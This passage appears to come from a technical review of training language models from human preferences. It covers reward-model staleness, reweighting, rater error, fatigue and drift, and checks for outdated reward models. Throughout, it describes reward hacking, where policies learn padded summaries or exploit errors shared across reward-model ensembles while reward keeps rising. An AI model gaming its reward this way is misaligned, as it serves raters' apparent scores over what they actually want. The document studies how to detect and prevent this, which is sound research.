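| Pair | Raters who prefer the 80-word summary | θ that fits this pair exactly |
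|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 words | 73% | 1 |
| 80 and 160 words | 88% | −0.5 |

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's pairs has summaries of 80 and 160 words, and the rest are of the other kind. As the number of comparisons grows, θ settles at 0.98, so the model predicts that raters would choose the padded summary 98% of the time. More data with the same mix of pairs only makes the estimate more precise.

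Suppose the current policy writes both kinds of pair equally often. Reweighting gives the padded pairs a weight of 500 and the others about 0.5, and θ settles at −0.35. The model then correctly predicts that most raters prefer 80 words to 160. It also predicts that 59% would prefer 60 words to 80, but only 27% would. No value of θ fits both kinds of pair, so reweighting finds the best compromise for the pairs the policy now writes.

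A two-dimensional test by Ackermann and colleagues had the same structure. They gave the task a bumpy reward surface and used a reward model with only four hidden units, too few to reproduce it. Ordinary training stalled early. When they refit the reward model with reweighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three stages, without any new answers.

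The correction becomes unreliable when a few comparisons carry most of the weight. About 20 of the team's 20,000 comparisons would be padded, and those 20 would account for half the total weight. The effective sample size, by a standard measure that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, would be only about 80 comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and its sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, it therefore takes four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

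### How well reweighting worked

For language models, the exact weights would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. The starting policies generated about 278,000 pairs of outputs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model simulated the rater. After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers refitted the policy's reward model to the same comparisons with new weights and made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

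The table shows how often the simulated rater preferred each policy's output to the dataset's reference answer. The last column is for three stages of training, with two reweighted refits.

| Task and model | Starting policy | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
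| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement was large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row is an average, taken over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as the simulated rater, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In one longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so reusing the same answers was bringing smaller gains. Three-stage training took 19% longer than ordinary training.

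It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weights. In a separate test on summaries, the researchers added parts of the method one at a time:

- Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons.
- Resetting the value network raised this to 60.0%.
- Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model unchanged, raised it to 67.5%.
- The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

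Moving the reference therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full gain without reweighting. Lowering β alone also improved ordinary training, but by less than the full method did.

The weights plausibly contribute little because they are flattened. If the current policy were 22,000 times as likely as the starting one to write each output in a pair, the exact weight would be about 480 million, but the flattened weight would be 1.02. Less flattening did not help. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weights. All four beat ordinary training, which had a win rate of 64.4%, but they also moved the reference.

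The derivation is sound, but these experiments are better evidence for training in stages with a moving reference than for reweighting itself. A team that wants to try reweighting should save each output's probability when the policy generates it. The method can't use comparisons of outputs from an unknown policy, which rules out many public datasets.

### Adapting to outputs that nobody has judged

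Reweighting uses only old outputs. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also use new ones that no rater has judged. Their method, DIAL, adds a second part to the reward model, called a critic. The critic looks at the model's internal representations of outputs and learns to tell the old, judged outputs from the new, unjudged ones. Training then changes the representations in two ways at once:

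- The old and new outputs become harder for the critic to tell apart.
- The reward model keeps predicting the raters' answers about the old outputs.

If this works, good new outputs have similar representations to good old ones and receive similar scores. The critic measures the gap between the two groups by Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one group would have to move to match the other. Unlike KL divergence, it still gives a useful number when the groups don't overlap.

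Wu and Choudhury tested this during reinforcement learning on XSTest, a set of questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 of these questions. After each pass through the questions, the policy wrote one reply to each, and the researchers adapted the reward model to those replies without new labels. On average over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model. The task is small and each question has a clear right answer, so it is much easier than judging summaries.

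The critic and the reward model change the representations in conflicting ways, which can make training unstable. Wu and Choudhury halved the learning rates every five passes to prevent this. They found that the same schedule did not help the version with a fixed reward model.

### Where corrections without raters run out

Reweighting can only emphasise comparisons that exist. A language model can in theory produce any text, but if the starting policy wrote a padded summary once in a million pairs, the team's 20,000 comparisons would probably include none to reweight.

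DIAL can match the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that has to find the odd one out, first in lists of fruit with one vegetable, then in lists of vegetables with one fruit. The model could make the two sets of lists look alike by treating fruit and vegetables as the same, while still following the wrong rule of choosing whatever is not a fruit. The invented team's model would make the equivalent mistake if it represented padded summaries similarly to the long, fact-filled ones that raters had liked.

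In another experiment in the same paper, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on judgements of short passages from student essays and used them to score whole essays, which were several times as long. The correlation with human scores was 0.52 without adaptation and 0.58 with DIAL. A reward model trained on human scores for whole essays reached 0.86, so DIAL closed about 18% of the gap between no adaptation and training on those human scores. A team whose policy has begun to write a new kind of output should therefore hold the next round of human rating earlier than planned.

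### Scoring outputs with a language model

Another proposal removes the fitted reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, pointed out that a reward model becomes stale as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. They had a general-purpose language model score the policy's outputs directly during training. The score is the average of the possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the language model gives to each. If it gives 60% to a rating of 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4.

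This avoids the staleness of a reward model trained on only one policy's outputs, because the scoring model was trained on a much wider range of text. Overoptimisation can still occur, since the policy can learn to produce outputs that the scoring model overrates. The scoring model's judgments also replace the raters' preferences, except where the instructions describe what the raters want. Scoring every output with a large model can also take far more compute than using a small reward model.

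Later results are encouraging but limited. The frozen judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed close to the truth for 100 training steps, but the questions had definite answers. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to compare summaries and found that it slightly favoured whichever came first, so during evaluation they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent choices as ties. The hypothetical team could use direct scores as a second opinion between rounds, particularly on faults that are easy to describe, such as padding, and still train mainly on its raters' answers.

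### Pairwise models under distribution shift

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed replacing the reward model with a pairwise model, which predicts which of two outputs is preferred without scoring each one separately. They argued that a pairwise model depends less than a reward model on which policy generated the outputs being compared.

Raters' preferences can go round in a circle, which shows why this matters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer bullet points to prose, 60% prefer prose to quotations, and 60% prefer quotations to bullet points. This can happen if different groups of raters have different rankings. A reward model can't represent the circle, so its scores depend on which pairs the team asked about:

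| Comparisons collected | Predicted preference for bullet points over quotations |
|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 50% |
| Only bullets against prose and prose against quotations | 69% |
| True figure | 40% |

A flexible pairwise model can store a separate prediction for each pair, so asking raters about one pair more often doesn't distort the others. But if raters never compared bullet points with quotations, its prediction for that pair is still a guess. A pairwise model therefore helps when the policy changes how often familiar kinds of output are compared, but not when the policy produces a new kind.

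Without a single score, the policy needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues train towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the example, that policy uses each style a third of the time. Bullet points then win an average of (50% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 50% of comparisons against it, as do the other two styles.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* later extended this approach to repeated batches of comparisons, each using outputs from the improved policy. Combining a general preference model with repeated batches suits a team whose raters disagree in consistent groups. It would not fix the padding mistake, because a pairwise model trained only on unpadded summaries can learn to prefer the longer one as easily as a reward model can.

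## Raters who tire or change their standards

People don't always answer the same question the same way. Some of the variation is random error, which comes from slips and close choices. Fatigue makes raters less careful as a round goes on. Rater drift is a lasting change in what a rater considers good, such as a growing taste for short summaries. The lengths of the rounds and the gaps between them affect each problem differently.

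| Problem | Long rounds | Long gaps between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | More answers to average it out | Time to find careless raters before training on their answers |
| Fatigue | Worse, if raters work long days | Time to rest |
| Rater drift | Small, unless a round lasts for weeks | More time for standards to move unnoticed |

### How often raters disagree or err

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same output as the best of four, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for agreement between researchers and hired raters. The main text reports 38% for cheerful text and 46% for Reddit summaries. The appendix lists those figures as agreement between pairs of hired raters, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and hired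 raters on the same two tasks.

These figures make people look less reliable than they are. Suppose every question has one best output, which each person finds with probability p, and that people who miss it pick one of the other three at random. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/3

Agreement of 60% corresponds to p = 76%, and 38% to p = 56%. Many of the questions also had no clear answer. One summary might be inaccurate and another incomplete, and honest raters can disagree about which is worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's faults instead, since two raters who name different faults may still accept that both descriptions are right.

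In their 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues checked raters' answers against the game score and found that people made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. They then tested a simulated rater at various error rates. Errors at the human level made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons contain any information about the score, and each wrong answer probably matters more.

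*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites several earlier works for the claim that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%.

Random errors make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. If 88% of answers would favour the shorter of two summaries and 10% of all answers are wrong, the share falls to 80%, and the fitted score difference falls from 2 to 1.4. For close preferences, answers with an error rate of e carry about (1 − 2e)² as much information as error-free ones. At a 10% error rate, the hypothetical team's 20,000 comparisons would carry about as much information as 12,800 error-free ones.

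Collecting more answers doesn't correct for raters who consistently want something other than the intended goal. In the Atari experiments, the contractors marked down clips of Montezuma's Revenge in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

### Which errors hurt most

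*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, provides six simulated raters:

- The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.
- The stochastic rater follows Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- The mistake rater gives some wrong answers at random.
- The skip rater declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
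- The equal rater calls a tie when the clips are about equally good.
- The myopic rater gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, running each setting ten times. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal raters, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake raters, which can give wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be less certain of every answer, did not help.

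On the harder walking task, skipped questions and ties gave better results than the oracle's answers. A team should therefore let raters skip a pair or mark it as a tie, because a forced guess can do more harm than a missing answer.

The benchmark also compared feedback sessions of equal size with sessions that shrank or grew during training. With the oracle as rater, neither alternative improved results much on most tasks. None of the six raters tires or changes its standards, so these tests can't show which schedule suits people who do.

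### Fatigue within a round

Few studies measure fatigue in preference comparisons. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three answer formats, with five annotators using each. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators chose between two outputs, by 0.06 on a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in a format that also records hesitation. With such small groups, the differences between formats may come from differences between the annotators. The rates also look steep. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 an hour would add up to nearly half the scale over a six-hour day.

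Tired raters may repeat the same answer more often. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, a task related to preference rating. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was steady for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches with more long runs.

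The invented team can watch for this at no extra cost. If the software shuffles which summary appears on the left, a careful rater should switch sides from one answer to the next about half the time. Each rater gives 500 answers in a round of 5,000, so the team should expect about 250 switches per rater. If a rater switches fewer than 225 times, the team has reason to look more closely.

Whether shorter sessions are worthwhile depends on the kind of error that fatigue causes. If fatigue adds only random errors, collecting more answers is the better remedy. Suppose each rater gets 5% of answers wrong at random in the first hour of a day and 1 percentage point more in each later hour. The average error rate is then 7.5% over a six-hour day and 5.5% over a two-hour one. By the (1 − 2e)² rule, the team could make up for the longer day's extra errors with about 480 more comparisons, or eight hours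 of rating in total. Switching to two-hour days would stretch the round from a day and a half to more than four days.

Tired raters may fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer summary without reading either. If 55% of careful answers would favour the shorter summary, the result becomes an even split when about 9% of all answers come from this habit, and it reverses if more do. Randomizing which side each summary appears on doesn't help, because these raters are choosing by length.

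*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions may distort many raters' answers in the same way, and that this distortion may carry through to the trained policy. If all ten raters start at nine and tire by three, their late errors won't cancel out. Mixing the order of the questions at least keeps the tired answers from falling mostly on one kind of summary.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two preference datasets lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

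A gap after each round gives the team time to find unreliable answers before fitting the reward model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. At that rate, the invented team would lose about 780 comparisons from a round of 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues found that for a short training run, the answers used to find good raters can easily outnumber those used for training. Filtering also changes whose preferences count, so before dropping anyone, the team should check how the results would change.

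### Standards that move between rounds

Scores on a fixed scale are especially prone to drift. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and raters adjusted their scores as the policy changed. A summary that got an 8 among poor ones might get a 6 among good ones, even if the rater's taste stayed the same. Comparisons avoid much of this because the rater judges both outputs at the same time.

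Raters' choices vary over time. When ten participants in the study of memory use repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models.

This result doesn't have to mean that anyone's standards moved. If each rater had a fixed preference and expressed it correctly 80% of the time, two answers would match with probability

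0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

Random error alone could therefore produce the whole effect. To separate it from drift, a team would also need to repeat questions after a much shorter gap. The kind of judgement also matters. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs of replies in reversed order after a substantial delay, but they were rating how similar the replies were, not which was better.

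Real changes in standards can occur as raters see more outputs and learn what is possible, or when new information or events change their views. The group of raters may also change, which looks like drift in the data even if each person is consistent. For a summariser trained over three weeks, new instructions or new staff seem more likely causes than a general change in taste.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

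One way to follow changing preferences is to count recent answers more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation. Its loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of

γ^k × (−log P)

where k is the comparison's age, counted as 0 for the newest time step. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's answer, with the score of each output A taken from the policy itself:

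score(A) = β × log(π(A)/π_ref(A))

where π is the policy being trained and π_ref the reference policy. The same weights can go into the loss of a separate reward model.

The theory assumes that preferences move by no more than a known total amount, B, over the T time steps. They may change gradually or all at once. Every time step must also supply some comparisons, and the policy must depend on a weighted sum of d known features. The recommended discount is then

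γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

In the researchers' small synthetic test, preferences rotated smoothly from one set of four features to another. The total movement was about 3.1, which gives γ = 0.94 with d = 8 and T = 101. In practice, the final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, although lower values needed more training steps. Keeping only the newest answers, using the best window length, eventually did about as well but also took longer.

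With n comparisons, the policy's shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences don't change. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. The bound also depends on √B, where B measures the total change in preferences. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to time, and the bound gets worse as data accumulates.

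Son and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on comparisons spread over 100 time steps and measured how often it predicted the latest preferences correctly.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary methods |
| Gradual move from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better than ordinary DPO |
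| Sudden change of the reward model that supplies the answers | Up to 20 points better when the change was large and late |
| No change | Same accuracy as ordinary DPO |

Late changes in preferences are hard for ordinary DPO because most of its data is out of date. If preferences change at step 81, only the last 20 steps reflect the new ones. Those steps get 20% of the weight in ordinary training and 65% with γ = 0.95. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the change made little difference.

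No person's preferences changed in these experiments. In the tests on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also set γ with a formula that uses the step at which preferences change. A change at step 51 gives γ = 0.91, and one at step 81 gives 0.76. A team that knew when the change happened could simply discard the answers given before it.

### What discounting costs if nothing changed

Suppose the invented team holds 20 rounds of 1,000 comparisons and multiplies a comparison's weight by 0.9 for each round that has passed since it was collected. A comparison ten rounds old then counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Suppose also that 70% of answers favoured long summaries in the first 15 rounds and 30% in the last five. The third column of the table shows the weighted share of answers that favour long summaries. The last column shows the effective sample size, measured as it was earlier for reweighting,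 which is the number of equally weighted comparisons the data would be equivalent to if preferences had never changed.

| Weight per round | Weight after ten rounds | Estimate after the change (true value 30%) | Worth if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 51% | 14,900 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 43% | 8,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 31% | 3,000 |

A weight of 0.9 discards a quarter of the data's value and still leaves the team's estimate on the wrong side of 50%. A weight of 0.5 follows the change closely but discards 85% of the value. Son and colleagues saw no loss when preferences stayed the same, although their discount reduced 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900. Their test may have been easy enough that 3,900 were sufficient.

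The effect of a given weight depends on the schedule. With four rounds of 5,000, a weight of 0.9 per round loses less than 2% of the data's value, but if preferences changed halfway, it would only move the estimate from 50% to 48%. With 312 online batches of 64, the same weight per batch would leave the data worth only about 1,200 comparisons. A team should therefore set the discount by calendar time, based on how fast standards might change.

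For the planned four rounds, the team should give all comparisons equal weight unless it has evidence of a change.

### Discarding answers only after a change

Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) tested waiting for such evidence in evolutionary search. In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, they simulated a decision maker who ranked five designs in each of nine sessions. At first, only two of the 4, 10 or 20 measured goals mattered to the decision maker. At the third session, they shifted some or all of the importance to other goals.

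After each session, the program does the following:

1. It identifies the goals that best explain the latest ranking.
2. It compares them with the goals the search is currently optimising.
3. If a new goal appears, it treats this as a change in preferences, discards the earlier rankings and updates the goals.
4. Otherwise, it adds the new ranking to the old ones.

The researchers compared this detection rule with keeping every ranking and with using only the newest. Using only the newest gave the worst results at every size of change, and also when there was no change. Detection worked best with large changes. When there was no change, keeping every ranking appears to have done considerably better than detection during the run, although the researchers report that detection led to better final designs in all cases.

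False alarms could explain why detection lagged when nothing had changed. Five designs can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 18 irrelevant goals vary independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one matches the decision maker's ranking perfectly, either forwards or in reverse. A language-model team would have thousands of answers per round, so chance matches would be much less of a problem. The rule also misses changes in the relative importance of goals if the same goals still matter.

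A successful search can also make every design equally good on some goal. That goal then no longer affects the rankings, and the program may drop it as if the decision maker had stopped caring about it. Shavarani and colleagues added 1% random noise to such goals to prevent this, which improved results on two of the four types of test problem. The invented team could make the same mistake. If every summary now includes the main fact, raters' choices will no longer show that they value it, although they would still reject a summary without it.

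Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping the old answers that agree with current preferences. This would save data, but if the system wrongly detected a change in the rater's preferences, it would discard the answers that could reveal the mistake.

### Correcting the first mistake

A system in use can learn of a change from people's reactions. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* has a proposition about an assistant that serves one user T times, while the user's preferences change at most K times. It covers cases where the assistant believes it knows what the user wants:

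- Without feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T.
- If the assistant updates after the first error following each change, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to K.

The first result holds because nothing the assistant observes before acting reveals when the user's preference changed, so it may go on serving Coke long after the user has switched to Sprite. The second result assumes that one correction reveals the new preference. With 1,000 requests and three changes, the assistant would then make about three mistakes.

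In a test of this, language models played 40 users of a household robot. After the users' preferences changed, an assistant that only asked questions before acting succeeded on 36% of new tasks, compared with 45% for an assistant with no memory. The first assistant rarely asked because it had stored the old preferences with high confidence. An assistant that learned from corrections after acting succeeded on about 68%.

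Rules that skip predictable questions have the same weakness, so the random sample of skipped pairs recommended earlier would also help to catch drift.

With periodic collection, nobody reports the first mistake until the next round. A similar delay leads to the T/B lower bound for changing rewards. During training, the next round can correct the reward model, but no later round can correct for a change that comes after the last one, so the finished policy is affected. This is a reason to hold the last round late and to collect some answers on the final policy before release.

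## Checking whether the preference model still holds

Between rounds, the invented team has plenty of data about its policy but no new answers from raters. Some of that data can warn that the reward model is out of date, but only people can confirm it. A practical routine starts with the free measurements:

1. Every 100 steps, have the policy summarise the same 500 articles, kept out of all training. Record its KL divergence, the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, and the distribution of scores.
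2. Halfway through each interval, or sooner if a measurement looks wrong, ask raters to compare a few hundred pairs of current summaries.
3. Work out how often the reward model predicted their answers, before training on any of them.
4. If it did badly, repeat some old questions to find out whether the outputs or the raters have changed.

### Signals that need no raters

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers also monitor it because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

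A low KL divergence from the reference policy is reassuring only if that policy wrote the outputs that raters judged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used dialogue data in which a separate 52-billion-parameter model had written the replies. A policy trained with such data can produce outputs unfamiliar to the preference model even when its KL divergence is zero.

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a problem that accuracy tests miss. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, using five random seeds for each of five pretrained language models. On familiar summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

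The researchers also had the policy write five summaries per prompt after every 2,000 steps of training. The reward models' rankings of these summaries agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models with different pretraining disagreed more than models that shared it, so the team should build its ensemble from different pretrained models if it can. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) flags unfamiliar outputs using an ensemble that needs less compute, with members trained on different parts of the data.

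The third signal is the distribution of scores. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that the starting policy's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average of 3 then means the current outputs score, on average, three standard deviations above the starting mean. Training raises this average whether or not the outputs improve, so a rise is not evidence of improvement.

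A more useful number is the share of current summaries that score higher than every summary raters have judged. In the earlier padding example, the highest score in the first round was 4, so padded summaries scoring 6 or 8 would be counted. An 80-word summary with an invented fact might still score 4, in which case it would not be counted.

### When reward models agree on a mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can't detect a shared error. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is its own. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

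expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Var means variance, and disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. The shared error c doesn't appear in the first formula, but averaging leaves all of it in the second. With five models:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
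|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The second ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the first, but its average score has five times the error variance.

Analyzing the scores alone cannot separate a summary's quality from an error that all the models share. If every model gives a padded summary 8 points, its quality could be 8 with no error, or 2 with a shared error of 6. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these apart requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

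Such errors occur in practice. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles, summaries became too short if the reward was for factual consistency and too wordy if it was for general quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models supplied the reward for solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

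The team should also track simple features such as length, number of bullet points and share of copied sentences. A sudden change in one of them is a good reason to ask raters, even if every reward model gives the new outputs high scores.

### Fresh comparisons on current outputs

The most direct check is to measure how often the reward model and the raters prefer the same output when comparing two from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues could calculate this share exactly in their two-dimensional test, and it fell quickly as the policy changed. A team with human raters has to estimate it from a sample.

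Random pairs of current summaries should make up part of the sample, but they may not reveal errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which policy training favours. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy on test comparisons may not match its usefulness for selecting outputs or training a policy. For some articles, the team could therefore generate 16 summaries and ask raters to compare the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random.

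Ziegler and colleagues asked validation questions at a constant rate, but these checked the policy rather than the preference model, by measuring how often the policy beat the starting one.

The reward model predicts a win rate too, and a gap between the predicted and actual rates is a clear warning. In the padding example, the figures against a 60-word starting summary are:

| Current summary | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Raters' actual win rate |
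|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 73% | 73% |
| 120 words | 95% | 50% |
| 160 words | 99% | 27% |

A policy's win rate against the starting policy could fall from 73% to 60% and still be above 50%, so a win rate above 50% doesn't show that the latest training helped. The team should also compare the current policy's summaries with those of the policy saved at the last round.

### How many answers a check needs

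If the reward model predicts a share p of n fresh answers correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 4.5 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Detecting a change takes more answers because the earlier accuracy is also an estimate. Suppose accuracy was 72% just after the last round, and the team wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 65%. With the usual 5% significance level, each of the two samples needs

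n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.07²

which is about 690 comparisons. Smaller samples can detect only larger falls:

| Comparisons in each sample | Margin at 70% accuracy | Fall from 72% detected 80% of the time | Rating time for one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 19 points | 1.7 hours |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 9 points | 6.7 hours |
| 690 | 3.4 points | 7 points | 11.5 hours |
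| 2,500 | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 42 hours |

The first sample needs no extra comparisons, because the team can keep 690 of a round's 5,000 answers out of the fit, measure accuracy on them, and add them to the training data later. The second sample does need extra comparisons. Collecting one in the middle of each of four intervals would take 2,760, or 14% of the 20,000-comparison budget. Samples of 100 would take only 2%, but they would reliably detect only a drop in accuracy to nearly the level of random guessing.

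Checking the reward model at the end of an interval takes almost no extra work if another round of rating follows. The team can have the old model predict the new round's 5,000 answers before refitting it, which measures its accuracy to within about 1.3 percentage points.

Accuracy can also fall without the reward model getting worse. As a policy improves, its outputs may become more alike, which makes raters' choices between them harder to predict. If the typical difference in true score shrinks from 1 to 0.5, even a perfect reward model's accuracy falls from 73% to 62%.

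As with the skipped pairs, the team can compare the model's actual accuracy with the accuracy its probabilities imply. If the probabilities imply 72% and the true accuracy is 65%, a sample of about 335 comparisons has an 80% chance of showing the gap. This works only if the probabilities were accurate just after the last fit, and the team can check that using the answers kept out of that fit.

Another check is to send some pairs to several raters. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer each question in a 5% sample. If raters agree less on new pairs than on old ones, the new pairs are probably harder.

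### Reusing the answers for training

Ziegler and colleagues reused their validation answers for training. This didn't distort the win rates they had already measured, because those depended only on which outputs raters chose. It didn't distort later win rates either, because those came from new answers about new outputs.

Measuring the reward model's accuracy requires having it predict each answer before it trains on that answer. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, followed this order when they trained a drone to fly loops. Before each refit, they tested five reward models on the newest answers and reset the worst one to random parameters.

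The listed settings suggest that each batch had only ten answers. A model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily get anywhere from five to nine right, so which model was reset probably depended largely on luck.

Reuse biases later checks in several situations:

- The team tests the reward model on answers it has already trained on. The model may remember them, so its accuracy looks too high.
- New test pairs summarise articles from the training data. The reward model may have learned what raters wanted from those particular articles, so the team should set aside separate articles for checks.
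- The team uses one sample to choose among several reward models and then quotes the winner's accuracy. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best of them will average about 73.5% on 400 comparisons.
- The team picks the saved policy with the highest measured win rate. That win rate is likely to be too high for the same reason, and the policy needs a new sample before release.

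Keeping one test set untouched for the whole project avoids these biases, but the test set's outputs come from an old policy. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that the preference model is accurate on current outputs.

### Have the outputs changed, or the raters?

When the reward model fails on fresh comparisons, the team can show raters some questions from an earlier round again. Combining the two results narrows down the cause:

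| Answers to old questions | Predictions on new outputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Good | No problem detected |
| Same as before | Poor | The outputs have shifted |
| Changed | Good | The raters have changed, but not in ways that affect the new pairs |
| Changed | Poor | The raters have changed, and the outputs may have shifted too |

If only the outputs have shifted, the old comparisons are still valid and the team needs comparisons of new outputs. If the raters' standards have changed, new comparisons will help, but the team may also need to discount the old ones.

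"Same as before" can't mean identical, so the team also needs the short-gap repeats described earlier to show how often answers change by chance.

The direction of the changes is further evidence of whether raters' standards have moved. Suppose raters judge 300 old pairs again, which takes only five hours, and change 96 answers. If the changes are random, about 48 should move towards the longer summary and 48 towards the shorter one, with a standard deviation of about 5. A split of 66 to 30 in favour of shorter summaries would be strong evidence that standards had moved.

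The team must choose the old questions at random. If it repeats only pairs in which raters first chose the longer summary, every changed answer will favour the shorter one, even if nobody's taste has changed. It should also swap the sides the two summaries appear on, and ask the original raters where possible.

Raters can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. If raters misjudge old and new outputs in the same way, their answers will be consistent and the reward model will predict them well.

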